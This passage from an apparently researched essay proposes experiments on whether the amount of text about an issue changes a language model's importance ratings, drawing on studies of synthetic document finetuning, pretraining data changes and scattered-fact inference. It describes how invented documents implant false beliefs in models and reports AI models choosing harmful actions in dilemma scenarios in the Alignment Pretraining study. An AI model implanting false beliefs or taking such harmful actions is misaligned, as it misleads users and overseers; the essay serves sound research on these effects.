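| Hypothesis | 50 documents, 2,000 deaths | 50 documents, 200,000 deaths | 1,000 documents, 2,000 deaths | 1,000 documents, 200,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings follow magnitude only | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Ratings follow discussion only | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Ratings follow both | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
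| Ratings follow magnitude, and repetition helps the model learn it | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

An increase from 2,000 deaths to 200,000 is 6.64 doublings, and an increase from 50 documents to 1,000 is 4.32. Suppose a model's ratings follow both, so that the higher toll adds 3 points and the extra documents add 2. The effect of magnitude, *a*, is then 3/6.64, or 0.45 points per doubling, and the effect of exposure, *b*, is 2/4.32, or 0.46. The model would still rate the deadly, little-discussed disease at 6 and the mild, much-discussed one at 5, so a test that recorded only which of the two it rated higher would not detect the effect of discussion.

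In the last row, the model rates a disease closer to the middle of the scale when the disease's toll appears only 50 times in its training text. Extra documents lower its ratings of mild diseases by a point and raise its ratings of deadly ones by a point, so the average effect is zero. The design includes both kinds of disease so that these changes cancel out.

The design can detect fairly small effects. The four copies together give 80 ratings at each level of exposure. If ratings of diseases in the same group typically differ by about a point, the standard error of the difference between the levels is about 0.16. An effect of 0.1 points per doubling would produce a difference of 0.43, or 2.7 standard errors. This estimate is slightly optimistic, because ratings from the same training run are not fully independent.

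As in the earlier tests, the stated tolls help show which of the four routes from discussion to a ranking is at work.

### Separating repetition from what comes with it

In the basic design every document repeats the toll, so a disease with 1,000 documents also gives the model twenty times as many chances to learn its toll as a disease with 50. Another arm of the experiment can fix this by giving every disease 50 documents that state the toll, and the high-exposure diseases 950 more that give no figures, such as a profile of a researcher or a note on the origin of the disease's name. If ratings rise while the stated tolls stay the same, the extra mentions must have raised the ratings.

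In a further arm, one disease appears in 1,000 separately written documents and another in 1,000 copies of a single article. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that a model could memorise a fact from a single wording and still fail to answer questions about it, while varied wordings enabled it to answer. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, followed their example and paraphrased each training question so that the model would not overfit to one template. If copies raise a disease's rating without making the model's stated toll more accurate, repetition itself is affecting the rating. Varied documents are closer to real training data, because developers remove many exact copies before training.

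Explicit claims of importance need a separate test, since a model may repeat writers' opinions. The tester can compare two diseases with the same toll, one that 50 documents all call one of the gravest threats to public health and another that 1,000 documents describe neutrally. A model that follows the number of mentions should rate the second disease as more important, while one that repeats opinions should rate the first higher. Adding the claim to 50 of the 1,000 neutral documents would show whether a model responds to the number of such claims or to the share of documents about a disease that make them.

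The tester can also vary how reliable the source appears. Suppose 1,000 anonymous forum posts report that a disease kills 200,000 people a year, while 50 reports from national statistics offices put the figure at 2,000. A model that weighs sources by reliability should output a figure close to 2,000. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) argue that training may lead models to rely more on reliable sources, so this is worth testing. If the model instead outputs 200,000, it has counted reports regardless of source. Giving the forum posts the lower figure for other diseases helps distinguish this from a general bias toward large numbers.

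### Implanting facts with synthetic documents

Researchers train models on invented documents to change what the models treat as true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) describes how a team led from Anthropic does this. The team starts with a detailed account of a world in which some claim is true and extracts its key facts. A language model then lists the types of document that might mention each fact, plans specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them. The team continues training the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Most of the main experiments used 40,000 documents and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now much less capable than the leading models.

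The method worked for all but the most implausible claims. The invented facts ranged from a false outcome of a recent news event to a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of distance instead of the square. After training on documents about the false law, Haiku used it to solve a physics problem. But when Wang and colleagues showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one.

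The same split could appear with invented diseases, so the design measures tolls, ratings and choices separately. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicated part of this work, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear-cut beliefs, so the choice of measure matters a lot. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe implanted facts and found that training on synthetic documents often, but not always, produces what they consider genuine belief. Stating the fact in a prompt or editing the model's internals directly did not.

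An implanted fact may also affect some judgments more than others. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions that were less similar in meaning to the training text. By analogy, extra documents about a disease might change a model's answer about deaths more than its advice to a foundation. The tester should report the two effects separately, since people are more likely to ask for advice.

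### Changing the pretraining text

Some researchers have varied how much text on a subject a model is trained on from the start. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about dangerous AI makes models behave worse. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline was trained on ordinary web text, and a second model on web text with documents about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing a difficult choice. The AI systems took the harmful action in one model's documents and the acceptable action in the other's.

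The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the harmful one. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503. The table shows the results before post-training.

| Training text | Harmful choices in scenarios the documents covered | Harmful choices in held-back scenarios |
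|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of added documents were about the same size, at roughly 2,800 documents per scenario. If only the amount of writing about AI mattered, both would have moved the answers in the same direction. Instead, one raised harmful choices by 6 percentage points and the other cut them by 36, so the documents' content mattered far more than their number. Removing text about AI changed both the amount and the content of the training text, so the fall from 45% to 31% can't be attributed to either alone. The main comparison also didn't include a model trained on extra neutral text about AI, which would have isolated the effect of amount.

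Some of the difference remained after post-training. When prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. But the model trained on text about harmful AI also chose it less often than the baseline. An effect on how models rank issues could likewise change direction after post-training.

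Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so their error bars show variation across eight versions of the prompt but not between training runs on the same text. Their questions also concerned how an AI system would act, not which problems matter most.

A study of grammar comes closer to the crossed design because it varied frequency and meaning separately. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, studied how a model learns that "The cup was dropped by a boy" is good English while "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. One theory is that learners notice that verbs like "last" rarely appear in the passive, and another is that they go by meaning, since dropping a cup affects it and a meeting does nothing to an hour. Frequency and meaning are correlated in ordinary text, much as an issue's magnitude is correlated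 with how much it is discussed.

To test the effect of frequency, the researchers deleted sentences from a training text of 100 million words. In one case they cut the passive uses of "drop" from 1,146 to 18 but kept nearly all of its 3,279 active uses, so that its ratio of active to passive uses matched that of "last". They then trained five new models and measured how much lower each one scored passive sentences than active ones. In all 12 verb combinations they tried, the gap widened for the altered verb but usually stayed smaller than the gap for the verb whose ratio they had copied. Frequency therefore caused only part of the models' judgment.

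Leong and Linzen also invented a verb and put it into between 0 and 2,000 active sentences. For some models, these sentences described actions that strongly affect their object, such as robbing a shop, and for others, actions that have little effect on it, such as hearing applause. The other sentences kept their original verbs, so the total amount of text stayed the same. The more active sentences containing the new verb a model was trained on, the lower it scored the verb's passive relative to its active. The verb's meaning had a much smaller effect, which was barely significant and opposite to the theory's prediction, although the paper's closing discussion describes it as agreeing with the theory. They found no sign that the effect of frequency depended on meaning.

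This shows that a crossed design can separate two causes that normally occur together. But its result about frequency is weak evidence about importance judgments, because the number of articles about a disease is not part of its death toll in the way that a construction's frequency is part of what makes it normal English.

### What a model can infer from scattered facts

The relevant evidence is fairly direct in both the grammar study and the basic disease design. Outside such experiments, evidence of an issue's magnitude is often spread across documents, such as one report on hospital deaths in one region and another report on those in a different region. *Connecting the Dots* tested whether models can combine such scattered evidence.

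The researchers gave five famous cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 questions and answers for each. Each answer gave the distance or direction between the coded city and another place, usually a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, with random errors of up to 200 kilometres in the distances. No document named the coded city or contained enough information to identify it. After training, the models named the right city 56% of the time, and GPT-4 did better. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples into a prompt, GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline, so the model had combined information through training that it could not combine from a prompt.

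This is encouraging because it suggests that a model could learn an issue's magnitude even if no document states the total. A tester could check this by training a model on documents that give the deaths from each invented disease only by district, then seeing whether its ratings still follow the worldwide totals.

But Treutlein and colleagues also found that the models favored famous cities. When the coded city was Ankara, the models identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Imprecision alone probably doesn't explain this, because the models could distinguish London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Istanbul and Ankara. The researchers attribute the error to a strong preference from pretraining for well-known cities. They report no rate for it, and Istanbul is also larger than Ankara, so the example does not show whether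 fame or size was responsible. The team chose famous cities for the main experiment to avoid this problem, so the 56% result applies only to cases in which a preference for famous names helps.

Another of their tasks shows that a model can have a strong bias and still respond to evidence. The researchers trained models on single flips of a coin that came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time, then asked which it was. Every model favoured 80%, but models trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly, and the team could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models by the strength of that preference. A test of importance should likewise compare ratings across different training texts. If a model gives every disease a high rating, the differences between its ratings can still show what it learned, even though the ratings themselves reveal little.

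### How far the results would carry over

Fine-tuning on invented diseases could make discussion seem more influential than it is in ordinary pretraining, because the added documents come at the end of training, when new text may have more influence. Tice's team found that inserting synthetic documents near the end of training changed the models' answers about as much as spreading ten times as many throughout. The tester can measure this effect by training two copies of a model on the same documents, spread evenly through training for one copy and saved until the end for the other.

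Fifty and 1,000 documents are also far fewer than a model reads about heart disease. Going from 5 million documents to 100 million is the same number of doublings as going from 50 to 1,000, but it may have less effect. In Leong and Linzen's experiment, the models' scores for sentences with the new verb rose until the verb had appeared about 1,000 times, and by then they matched the scores for ordinary verbs. Adding groups with 5,000 and 20,000 documents would show whether *b* shrinks as exposure grows.

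Small models may depend on frequency more than large ones, as they did when comparing rivers and cities. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Models were more likely to give the real capital when the country appeared often in their training text. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, also gave the real capital for rarer countries. Yu and colleagues did not set the frequencies, so their result is a correlation, but it suggests that 50 documents might teach a toll to a large model and not to a small one. Running the disease experiment at several sizes within one model family would show whether *b* falls as models grow. Researchers with access to stronger models can test those too. Anthropic has run synthetic-document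 experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though these are now behind the frontier.

An invented disease also lacks the related facts that a model learns about a real one. A model trained on an inflated death toll for malaria can compare it with what it has learned about mosquito nets, affected countries and past campaigns. Repetition may matter more for a disease that exists only in the tester's documents, because the model has no such facts to use. A model might even treat the disease as fictional. Wang and colleagues found that models often refused to answer questions about invented events, treating them as events that happened after their training ended. Even after fine-tuning, about 20% of answers were refusals. The tester should compare refusal rates between groups, because a model that treats a disease as real after 1,000 documents but not after 50 would seem to rate its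 importance by exposure.

Finally, a larger set of documents will mention more hospitals, countries and patients, any of which could make a disease seem larger. The model that writes the documents may also add words such as "devastating" without being told to, and the tester should search for these and remove them. Document quality can affect the results too. Wang's team found that a bug had left some of its draft documents inconsistent with one another, which made the revision step look more useful than it was. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers regardless of what is in the documents. *What happens when you train models on false facts* controls for this by training other copies of the model on a similar amount of unrelated text, and a test of importance judgments could do the same.

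### Removing text about a real issue

The reverse experiment uses a real hazard instead of an invented issue. The tester removes most of the text about the hazard, trains a new model on what remains, and checks whether the hazard falls in the ranking. Tornadoes would be a good choice, since they get a lot of coverage but have a small toll. The tester has to keep the mortality tables and official reports that give the toll, or the new model will lose information about the hazard's magnitude as well as exposure to discussion of it.

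The filter does not have to be perfect. If tornadoes appear in 100,000 documents and the filter misses 5% of them, the remaining 5,000 are still a twentyfold cut in exposure, the same 4.32 doublings as in the disease experiment. Removing the wrong documents is a bigger problem. Searching for "tornado" will also remove articles about sports teams with that name and much of what the model would have learned about storm insurance or the weather in Oklahoma. The tester should therefore train a comparison model on text with the same number of unrelated documents removed, and replace the missing documents in both sets with other text. Tice's team took the second of these steps when it removed documents about AI. Its filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the team replaced those documents by repeating others it had kept.

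Any filter also leaves indirect evidence in the training text. *Connecting the Dots* gives reason to think that a model could still infer something about tornadoes from building codes, insurance prices and weather records. This is a serious weakness for a developer trying to erase dangerous knowledge, but it matters less here, because the tester wants to reduce how often tornadoes appear without hiding how deadly they are.

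Cost is the main obstacle. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours to train on an H100, a specialised AI chip. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, one run costs 40,000 dollars, so five runs with the tornado text and five without it would cost 400,000. Smaller models are cheaper, but Leong and Linzen still needed two days to train each of the 125 they report for their deletion and substitution experiments, and models that size would probably have learned too little to rank causes of death. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models might rank them poorly, since after post-training they answered only about 11% of the questions correctly on PopQA, a test of factual recall.

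A much cheaper alternative to a pretraining run is to continue training an existing model on text about a real issue that people seldom discuss. The tester picks a disease with a large, well-documented burden, checks that the model can already state its toll, and trains the model on thousands of accurate documents about other aspects of the disease, such as its history or biology. The tester adds no documents about a control disease with a similar toll. If the model's importance rating of the first disease rises relative to the control while both stated tolls stay the same, exposure has changed the model's judgment.
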